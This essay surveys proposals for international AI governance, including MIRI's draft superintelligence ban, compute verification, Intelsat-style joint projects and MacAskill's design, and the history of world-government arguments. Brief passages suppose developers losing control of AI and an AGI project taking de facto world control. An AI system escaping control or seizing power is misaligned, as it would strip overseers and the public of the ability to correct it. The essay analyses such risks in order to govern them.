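The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has published the most detailed draft ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

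The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring and could use only methods from an approved list, while smaller ones would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but developers could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations. The ban would be strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 and which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Members would presume that anyone who broke the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent, as with an unlicensed uranium mine under the 1946 plan.

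Members would also move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Outside these centres, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. But training keeps getting more efficient, and after three years of the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days.

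The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

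An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and could act only by consensus. In an emergency, the head of its technical staff could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency power is a sensible way to keep the rules up to date. The consensus rule is riskier, because the council's tasks include approving short-notice inspections and either government could apparently block one on its own territory. Each would have to rely heavily on its own satellites and spies, whose work the draft expressly supports.

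A violator would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt the project by other means, and Scher and colleagues cite past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements. Disruption could mean sabotage or air strikes, but these would hardly be a credible threat against a nuclear power.

States outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The draft needs a measure like this because a halt that binds only the leading countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

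A halt could also cause deaths by delaying medical research. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 12 million deaths. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, which corresponds to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. A halt that removed this risk would clearly be worth it. If the risk were 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths, a halt would not be worth it unless one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. People who agree about the value of AI can therefore disagree about a halt because they estimate the danger differently. The draft reduces the harm from a halt somewhat by allowing specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

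Keeping the existing chips in use preserves some benefits but shortens the warning of a breach. A government that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 96,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about a month. The 1946 plan was meant to give a year's warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more, but they chose a more permissive treaty that governments might accept.

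### An inspection or certification agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA checks governments' accounts of their nuclear material by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. It aims to detect within about a month if a state diverts eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. If a state breaks its agreement with the IAEA, the agency's board reports the breach to the Security Council.

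An AI agency could count chips in a similar way. About 960 chips of the kind described above could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to notice quickly if 960 went missing. If the world had 20 million such chips, 960 would be about one in every 21,000.

The nuclear model has a serious political weakness. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would need its strongest powers in the two countries that lead in AI, and both could veto any Security Council penalty.

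Civil aviation offers a less intrusive model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but countries can restrict foreign airlines whose governments supervise them poorly. In May 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023.

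*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar body for AI. It would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. National regulators would do most of the inspecting, so international staff would not need constant access to every laboratory.

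This could work well on a country that depends on foreign markets and chips, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It also leaves out military projects. Aviation inspectors also know much more about what makes an aircraft safe than anyone knows about what makes advanced AI safe. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. An agency could therefore check that a developer had followed the agreed procedure, but could not certify that the system was safe.

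### The Intelsat model

Some proposals call for governments to build the most powerful AI together. These proposals are usually modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead recommends Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as the best humans.

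Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their use of the system, initially estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But important decisions needed at least 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. On some questions, such as budgets and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could not block these decisions indefinitely.

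The arrangement worked. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. Members made most decisions unanimously. The founders had agreed to replace the original terms later, and the new terms, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. A rival Soviet system remained small.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share control of a strategic technology. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but shared control to win over developing countries during the Cold War. That motive may be weaker for AI, which might itself give one country military supremacy. Armed forces also had their own satellites, so sharing Intelsat did not mean sharing the most sensitive systems.

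### MacAskill's design for a joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts the Intelsat model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

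The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Members would need its permission for any other run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft prohibition. Countries that stayed outside but kept to the same limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. Countries that exceeded the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

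The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

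The voting rule may constrain the United States less than it appears. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The only real check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, and MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves that out. Because the treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, the United States could also block any penalty against itself.

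MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. If a government tried to seize the project, these safeguards would matter more than votes, but they would protect a stored model much better than one already running in a data centre that its troops had surrounded.

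The project might also start the race it is meant to prevent. MacAskill admits that China is less likely to join this coalition than a UN-led project, and that its absence could lead to racing or conflict. The promised benefits give China a reason not to race, but only if it trusts the coalition to deliver them after gaining superintelligence. The larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would accept in return for more control over its development.

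### Could the first project become a world government?

MacAskill cares so much about who controls the project because of an argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. Suppose the first project to build AGI can make it follow instructions, and the project's board decides what those instructions are. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project may reach superintelligence well before anyone else. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm its rivals and stop others from building superintelligence. In that case, the board would govern the world in practice, even if no country had voted for a world government.

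Several things could prevent this. The developers might lose control of the AI, progress might be slow enough for competitors to catch up, or other countries might demand a share of control by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule out a takeover, not that it is the most likely outcome.

The paper concludes that a coalition of democratic governments would be safer than a single government or company, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. The founding agreement should be temporary, and each country's voting weight should be fixed. If votes depended on population, a country might gain power by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens.

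However, a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain and most of the strongest armies, leaving fewer outsiders able to resist it. Its promises to those outsiders would be worth little once nobody could enforce them. The plan to renegotiate could be hard to enforce too. MacAskill's treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but by then AGI might have made the United States strong enough to ignore its partners. The United States did give up its majority in Intelsat, but its satellites had never given it that much power.

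A joint project could begin with authority over a single technology and end with authority over everything. This would be a problem under premise 4, that a general world government adds more danger than safety. A prohibition would avoid this problem as long as it held, but a secret project that broke it might have no equal competitor.

### Red lines, UN bodies and the Manchester Compact

Most governments have so far preferred broad principles. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel prizewinners, issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviors of AI, with strong means of enforcement. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

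Red lines allow governments to agree on which outcomes to prohibit without first agreeing on a technical limit. But compliance with them can be harder to check than compliance with limits on chips. Foreign inspectors can count the processors in a data centre, but nuclear powers are unlikely to let them examine the software that controls their missiles.

The UN's efforts are more modest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The vote shows wide support for shared scientific advice, but the two states opposed were Paraguay and the United States, which leads the world in AI.

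The newest proposal is the Manchester Compact. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt four "guardrails". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), these are that:

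- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become real obligations, since a government can easily tell whether a company has let an expert in. The first sets the right goal, but nobody can yet show that a very advanced system meets it. The announcement includes no penalties, and G20 agreements are political promises without legal force, so each government would have to turn the Compact into law. Britain itself is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports, although some in Parliament want stronger rules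 at home.

### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

An agreement with real limits would need inspectors to know where the chips are, whether anyone has built a secret data centre, and what the chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest to track. A few firms design nearly all of the most advanced ones, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company builds the machines needed to print them. Governments could require these firms to record every sale. A chip could also help prove its location by replying to a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code or disconnects the chip.

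Finding chips already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and surprise inspections. Old chips will still matter when new ones greatly outnumber them, as they soon will, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total. American export controls could also make tracking harder in the long run by encouraging China to build its own supply chain.

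Electricity use can reveal a large data centre. Including servers and cooling, an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 96,000 of them would draw about 134 megawatts. Satellites could probably spot the building, power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster of 960 chips would need only 1.3 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory. Inspectors could therefore detect violations of a high training limit much more easily than violations of a low one, even though a low limit may be safer.

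The least developed part is checking what chips are doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a permitted training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check the developer's account.

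With 20 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 48,000 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 960 used in an illegal run. If the run used 96,000 chips, they would have to examine only about 480. Sampling cannot find chips that are missing from the inspectors' list.

Inspectors could also monitor or restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while those answering users' questions usually need less contact with distant chips. This distinction is becoming less clear because models now do much of their learning from their own attempts at problems, and generating those attempts looks a lot like ordinary use.

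*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. But a government determined to cheat would try to defeat several layers at once, for example by choosing loyal staff for an undeclared site.

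Sales records, satellite images, power data and on-site inspections could already support a rough check on the largest data centres if governments allowed access. Tamper-resistant chips and reliable ways to check workloads without exposing company secrets still need research. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. This is practical but would require unusual trust between the United States and China.

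### Where governments stood in December 2026

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become. Existing binding rules mostly apply within one country or region.

| Measure | Legal status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on companies that offer models in the EU | Exempts military and national security uses |
| American chip export controls | Binding under US law | Do not limit American developers |
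| Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Concerns human rights and democracy; no limit on capability |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement | Restricts no system |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Political agreement | No announced means of verification |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory | Exclude military AI |
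| Manchester Compact | Proposal | No agreed text |

The EU's law goes furthest towards managing catastrophic risk. Developers of the most capable general models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The law also applies to American companies that want European customers, but a company could still develop a dangerous model outside the EU and use it only internally.

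The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

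An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI agent attacked foreign computers without its developer's permission. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Presidents Xi and Trump sounded quite different on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

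Reports differ on what Trump said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would rule out strict domestic laws as well as international ones. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation, an objection to international rules. In either case, the United States would not currently accept a treaty like the draft prohibition.

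China's position is more open to cooperation, but Xi committed the country to very little. Neither leader offered to limit his own country's training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

They did find common ground on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is broader than a November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is easy to keep today, since few commanders want to hand over such decisions, and it would not stop either country from building superintelligence.

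In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This belief may be a bigger obstacle to binding limits than the lack of good verification, because a government that considers its lead a safety measure will not want to stop advancing even if it can check that its rival has stopped. A serious incident, or evidence that neither country could control its own systems, might change that view.

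Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

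## World government and the case for it

Supporters of world government expect great powers to refuse outside control of their most dangerous projects as long as states remain sovereign, so they want a single body with authority over every state. They disagree about how much power it should have.

A unitary world state would have final authority over everything. Nations might survive as administrative regions, but the central government could merge or abolish them, as France merged many of its regions in 2016. In a world federation, a constitution would divide power between the world government and the nations, and neither could take the other's powers by ordinary law. A world state restricted to security would control the world's major weapons and leave nearly everything else to the nations. Of the three, this is the closest to Ord's minimal set of rules, though it would still be a state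 with an army.

### World states restricted to security

Albert Einstein argued for several versions of a restricted world state. In 1945 he wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to hand all their military strength to a new government. He suggested that one negotiator from each country settle the government's constitution. TIME reported that practical internationalists "maintained a polite silence" on this idea.

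In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) proposed a world government in which nations would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. To weaken local loyalties, soldiers would serve in mixed units away from home, as many had in the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Each country's citizens would elect its representatives by secret ballot, but the country would not otherwise have to be a democracy. No member could leave. Einstein wanted the government to deal only with security, but he was not sure this would be possible, because economic crises can also lead to war.

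In *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950), Einstein called for a "restricted world government", meaning a judicial and executive body that could decide questions of immediate concern to nations' security. He thought that even a joint declaration to work towards one would considerably reduce the danger of war.

In their 1958 book *World Peace through World Law*, the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the UN Charter so that nations would disarm in stages over ten years, until a World Peace Force was the only military force left. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* explains that an Assembly elected by the world's people would take over responsibility for peace from the Security Council, and no country would have a veto. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. A 15-person tribunal could recommend solutions to political disputes, and the Assembly could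 make these binding by a four-fifths vote.

Governments briefly discussed something similar. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general disarmament, including inspections without a veto and a UN peace force. Baratta blames the failure to carry them out on the insecurity of a world without order and on events such as the Cuban missile crisis. But the two governments had already disagreed on a basic point about inspections. The Soviet Union would let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons but not check how many remained.

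Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, propose a modern version of the peace force, with between 600,000 and 1.2 million full-time volunteers and no more than 5% from any one country. They estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person worldwide, compared with $234 per person for the world's present armed forces. But the United States alone spends several times $150 billion a year on its military, so the new force could keep the peace only if the great powers had already disarmed.

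The sociologist Amitai Etzioni wanted to build on existing cooperation instead of starting with a constitution. According to The National Interest's *Questions from a Communitarian*, he saw the coalition against terrorism that formed after the attacks of September 2001 as the foundation for a "Global Safety Authority". He thought other dangers, such as the SARS epidemic, required further global authorities. His wider approach, set out in his 2004 book *From Empire to Community*, requires much less of governments at the start than the proposals of Einstein or of Clark and Sohn. But the coalition depended on American leadership, and within two years its members had split over the invasion of Iraq. A coalition that depends on one great power is also unlikely to restrain it.

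### A singleton need not be a government

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton.

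A singleton could be a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. If obeying it costs a country $30 billion a year, and good treatment by the whole world would be worth $100 billion a year, joining pays once followers account for more than 30% of the world. Each new follower makes joining more attractive to the remaining countries. If the code came to coordinate behaviour worldwide, Bostrom would count it as a singleton, even without a parliament, army or capital. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban works in a similar way for a single group of chemicals.

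Conversely, a world government would not be a singleton if a rebellious region could defeat it, or if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Bostrom's definition depends on what an agency can do, regardless of what its constitution permits. A world state restricted to security could therefore be a singleton even if it never collected taxes, because nobody could stop it from collecting them.

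### When a narrow authority becomes a government

Four questions help show whether a body with a narrow remit has become a government. Does it hold the strongest armed force? Does it command individuals without going through their national governments? Can it enlarge its own powers? Does it forbid its members to leave? The table applies these tests to two existing bodies, two proposals and a minimal set of rules strong enough to stop a great power.

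| Body | Strongest force? | Commands individuals? | Enlarges its own powers? | Forbids exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Yes, many of its laws apply directly | No, treaty changes need every member's consent | No |
| UN Security Council | No, it relies on members' forces | Mostly through states | Partly, by interpreting "threat to the peace" broadly | The Charter has no exit clause |
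| Einstein's 1947 plan | Yes | Its soldiers, at least | Possibly, over the economy | Yes |
| Clark and Sohn's plan | Yes | Yes, through world courts | Yes, through easier amendment | In effect, since a state that left would have no army |
| Minimal set | Preferably not | Sometimes | Only within listed subjects | Yes, or it makes leaving useless |

Enforcement by force is the hardest test for a minimal set of rules. To defeat a great power, an authority would need to be stronger than that country's whole military. In practice the great powers would have to disarm first, so the rules would need to cover every tank and warship as well as the most dangerous weapons, and would no longer be minimal. The authority could instead control something an offender needed, such as enriched uranium, AI chips or part of its nuclear launch codes, and rely on other members to impose sanctions. This would be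 less reliable against a determined great power, but the authority would have no army to use against its own members.

The power to command individuals matters because punishing a whole country may mean war. From 1781 to 1789, under the Articles of Confederation, the US Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not tax or conscript anybody. The Constitution that followed let the federal government tax citizens and try them in its own courts. *World Peace through Law* (Ranney 2009) reports that world federalists think law is worth having only if it can be enforced on individuals.

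A minimal set of rules could leave most arrests to national police, but police would be unlikely to arrest their own leaders for running a forbidden programme. The authority would therefore need some direct powers, such as interviewing scientists in private and issuing warrants that other countries would enforce if a suspect travelled.

The remaining two tests are easier to meet through drafting. Amendment rules could confine the authority to its listed subjects. The rules would also have to prevent states from escaping their obligations on three months' notice, as current weapons treaties allow, for instance by keeping the central prohibitions binding on a state after it left.

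A minimal set of binding rules could therefore stop just short of being a government. Assadi draws the line earlier in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, holding that global organisations become a world government once they move beyond weak rewards and penalties and enforce their decisions directly. By that standard, Ord is proposing a very small world government. Whatever people call it, the authority would be most dangerous if it had both superior force and the ability to enlarge its own powers, because its members could not then hold it to its original task.

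### The argument from anarchy

The oldest argument for world government starts from the lack of any judge above states. In the early 14th century, Dante reasoned that two equal rulers who quarrel need a third with authority over both. A fuller version uses the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account in *Leviathan* (1651) of why people need a government:

1. If people can kill one another and nobody can enforce their promises, they have reason to arm and even to strike first, although all of them would prefer peace.
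2. States are in the same position towards one another.
3. People escape this position by submitting to a common power, so states should do the same.

Assadi uses a modern account of war to explain why promises fail even between rational states. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and would each lose $20 billion by fighting. War would leave the first with an expected $40 billion and the second with $20 billion, so both would do better by dividing the territory 60–40. But its new land might make the first country strong enough to demand the rest. Without a world government to guarantee the division, the second may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a 40% chance of winning.

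Hobbes himself did not think states needed a ruler above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he thought states protect their subjects' livelihoods, so a world of rival states is less miserable than a world of rival individuals. He also thought leagues between states could be useful while they lasted. His case for doing without a world ruler was stronger in 1651 than it is now, because no government can reliably protect its people from a large nuclear attack.

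The comparison between people and states is also weak because a common power does not guarantee peace. The United States had one in 1861, when a civil war began that killed more than 600,000 people. Governments may also be able to guarantee their promises without a common power. Assadi mentions a proposal for countries to deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, and another for rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce their agreement.

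Such machines would be hard to trust. In a 2015 programming contest, the winner wrote code that appeared to verify nuclear warheads correctly but could accept an object with very little nuclear material. Still, unless all such methods fail, the argument from anarchy shows only that states need some way to enforce promises, not that they need a general government.

### Einstein and Russell after the war

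Einstein added two premises to the argument from anarchy. He thought that war was inevitable as long as great powers remained sovereign, and that little of civilisation would survive a war fought with plentiful atomic bombs. He concluded that nations had to create a common power before the next war. He believed that world government was certain to come eventually, but that a victor who established it through war could maintain it only by keeping the world permanently militarised.

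The obvious obstacle was the Soviet Union. Einstein wanted to invite it to join and, if it refused, to begin without it. The new government would keep no military secrets and would admit Soviet observers to every session. He acknowledged "great peril" in this plan, and an alliance of all the other countries' armies would surely have alarmed Moscow, however open its meetings were. Four leading Soviet scientists criticised his views in a 1947 essay because they regarded world government as a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. *Doctor Einstein Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948) reprints the essay with his answer.

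The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a similar government but was readier to use threats to get it. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, describes Russell's 1947 proposal for an authority with a monopoly on major weapons. Its only task would be to prevent aggression, which Russell defined as any act of war the authority had not approved. He considered the Baruch Plan an enormously important first step. After the Soviet Union rejected it, Russell wrote to Einstein that the only hope for peace was to frighten Russia, and he was even willing to consider a preventive war.

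Einstein objected that the American plan demanded more of the Soviet Union than of the United States, and that publishing Russell's view would make a preventive war more likely. Any plan to create a world government by pressure has a serious problem, since the attempt might start the war it was supposed to prevent. Rousseau made a similar objection in 1756 to a proposed European federation, which he thought only a revolution could bring about.

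The case for creating a world government by coercion can easily mislead, because it depends heavily on the assumed chance of a catastrophic war. Suppose that chance is 1% a year, and a world government would lower it to 0.1%. Over a century, the chance of avoiding such a war would rise from 37% to 90%. On these figures alone, it would be worth accepting a risk of almost 60% of causing the war while setting up the government. If the yearly chance without one is instead 0.2%, the acceptable risk falls to less than 10%. Nobody knows the true figure accurately enough to rely on such a calculation, which also ignores the option of reducing the danger by treaty.

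In 1955 Russell and Einstein signed a manifesto that urged governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. Russell still advocated world government, and he titled a 1958 speech *Only world government can prevent the war nobody can win*.

### The nuclear argument

The historian Campbell Craig made a later version of the nuclear argument in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*. Nuclear war remains possible as long as sovereign states have nuclear weapons. Deterrence makes it less likely but would have to work indefinitely, and it nearly failed in 1962 over Cuba, which Craig considers a relatively small issue. New technology is unlikely to remove the danger, because cheap decoys can defeat missile defences and a country that struck first could not be sure of destroying every enemy weapon. Craig concludes that the only apparent way to end the danger permanently is an authority strong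 enough to stop states from acquiring nuclear arsenals.

Craig is right to distrust deterrence. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war between great powers, but the chance of that would have been about 45% even if the annual risk had been 1%. The record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is much lower than that.

Existential security requires a low risk of permanent catastrophe, which is less demanding than making nuclear war impossible. Verified cuts to a few hundred warheads per country might achieve much of that security without a world government. A world state also could not abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so a civil war within it could become nuclear.

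*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* responds to the objection that world government is impractical by pointing out that hostile groups have repeatedly merged into larger states, and that the European Union would once have seemed absurd. This is a good reply to the claim that a world state is impossible, but many earlier mergers came about through conquest or fear of a common enemy. A world state would have no outside enemy, and trying to conquer a nuclear power could cause the catastrophe that world government is meant to prevent.

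### Competition and the choice of a future

Assadi argues that world government is worth considering because competition could lead even a peaceful world to a future that almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an evolutionary future. The spread of farming is a possible precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming could support more people on the same amount of land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

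Something similar could happen to digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The most productive would spread, and competition might gradually remove any goals that did not help them work or reproduce. In an extreme case, they might even lose consciousness. If competition left the future drastically worse than it could have been, this could count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

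Assadi identifies three things that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or a defensive advantage so great that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If one assumes that such a future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

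If each probability were 50%, the result would be 12.5%. For the result to fall below 1%, three equal probabilities would each have to be below about 22%. Assadi proposes no particular figures and notes that the overall probability should be lower if humanity may go extinct first. Dismissing the possibility therefore requires considerable confidence about the distant future.

A world government may not be necessary, since coordination could be enough. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They enforced the system themselves. Coordinating the whole world would be far harder, but Assadi thinks promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. A world government would also have to last, and even one that survived for a million years would cover only a tiny fraction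 of the time Earth can support life.

### Is a world state inevitable?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable and guessed that it would take about 200 years to form. As Jebari and Adler (2025) explain in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, his argument depends on people's desire for recognition, meaning acceptance as equals with their own identity. In Wendt's view, a dominant country cannot easily keep denying others recognition, because they resist and because it places little value on respect from people it considers inferior. States therefore come to recognise one another, fight more limited wars and cooperate against aggressors, but a great power can still abandon this arrangement. Wendt concludes that only a world state can turn recognition into an enforceable right, and that every other system will eventually break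 down.

The desire for recognition can also lead to more states. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies wanted independence. Wendt could reply that a world state would protect these nations better than their own armies can, but the most powerful countries would gain less from it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that states without an authority above them must seek power to survive, and that strong states use international institutions for their own ends. He also thinks that oceans make global conquest impractical. Jebari and Adler reply that modern technology has weakened this barrier, although nuclear deterrence remains a strong one.

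Even if Wendt is right that a world state is inevitable, humanity must survive long enough to form one. At Ord's estimate of one in six per century, the chance of an existential catastrophe within 200 years would be about 31%.

In a paper for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler use predictions like Wendt's to support the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. They argue that several leading theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", which could be anything from a close union of sovereign states to a world state. Such a system would make great-power war less likely, slow arms races and help countries cooperate against dangers such as pandemics.

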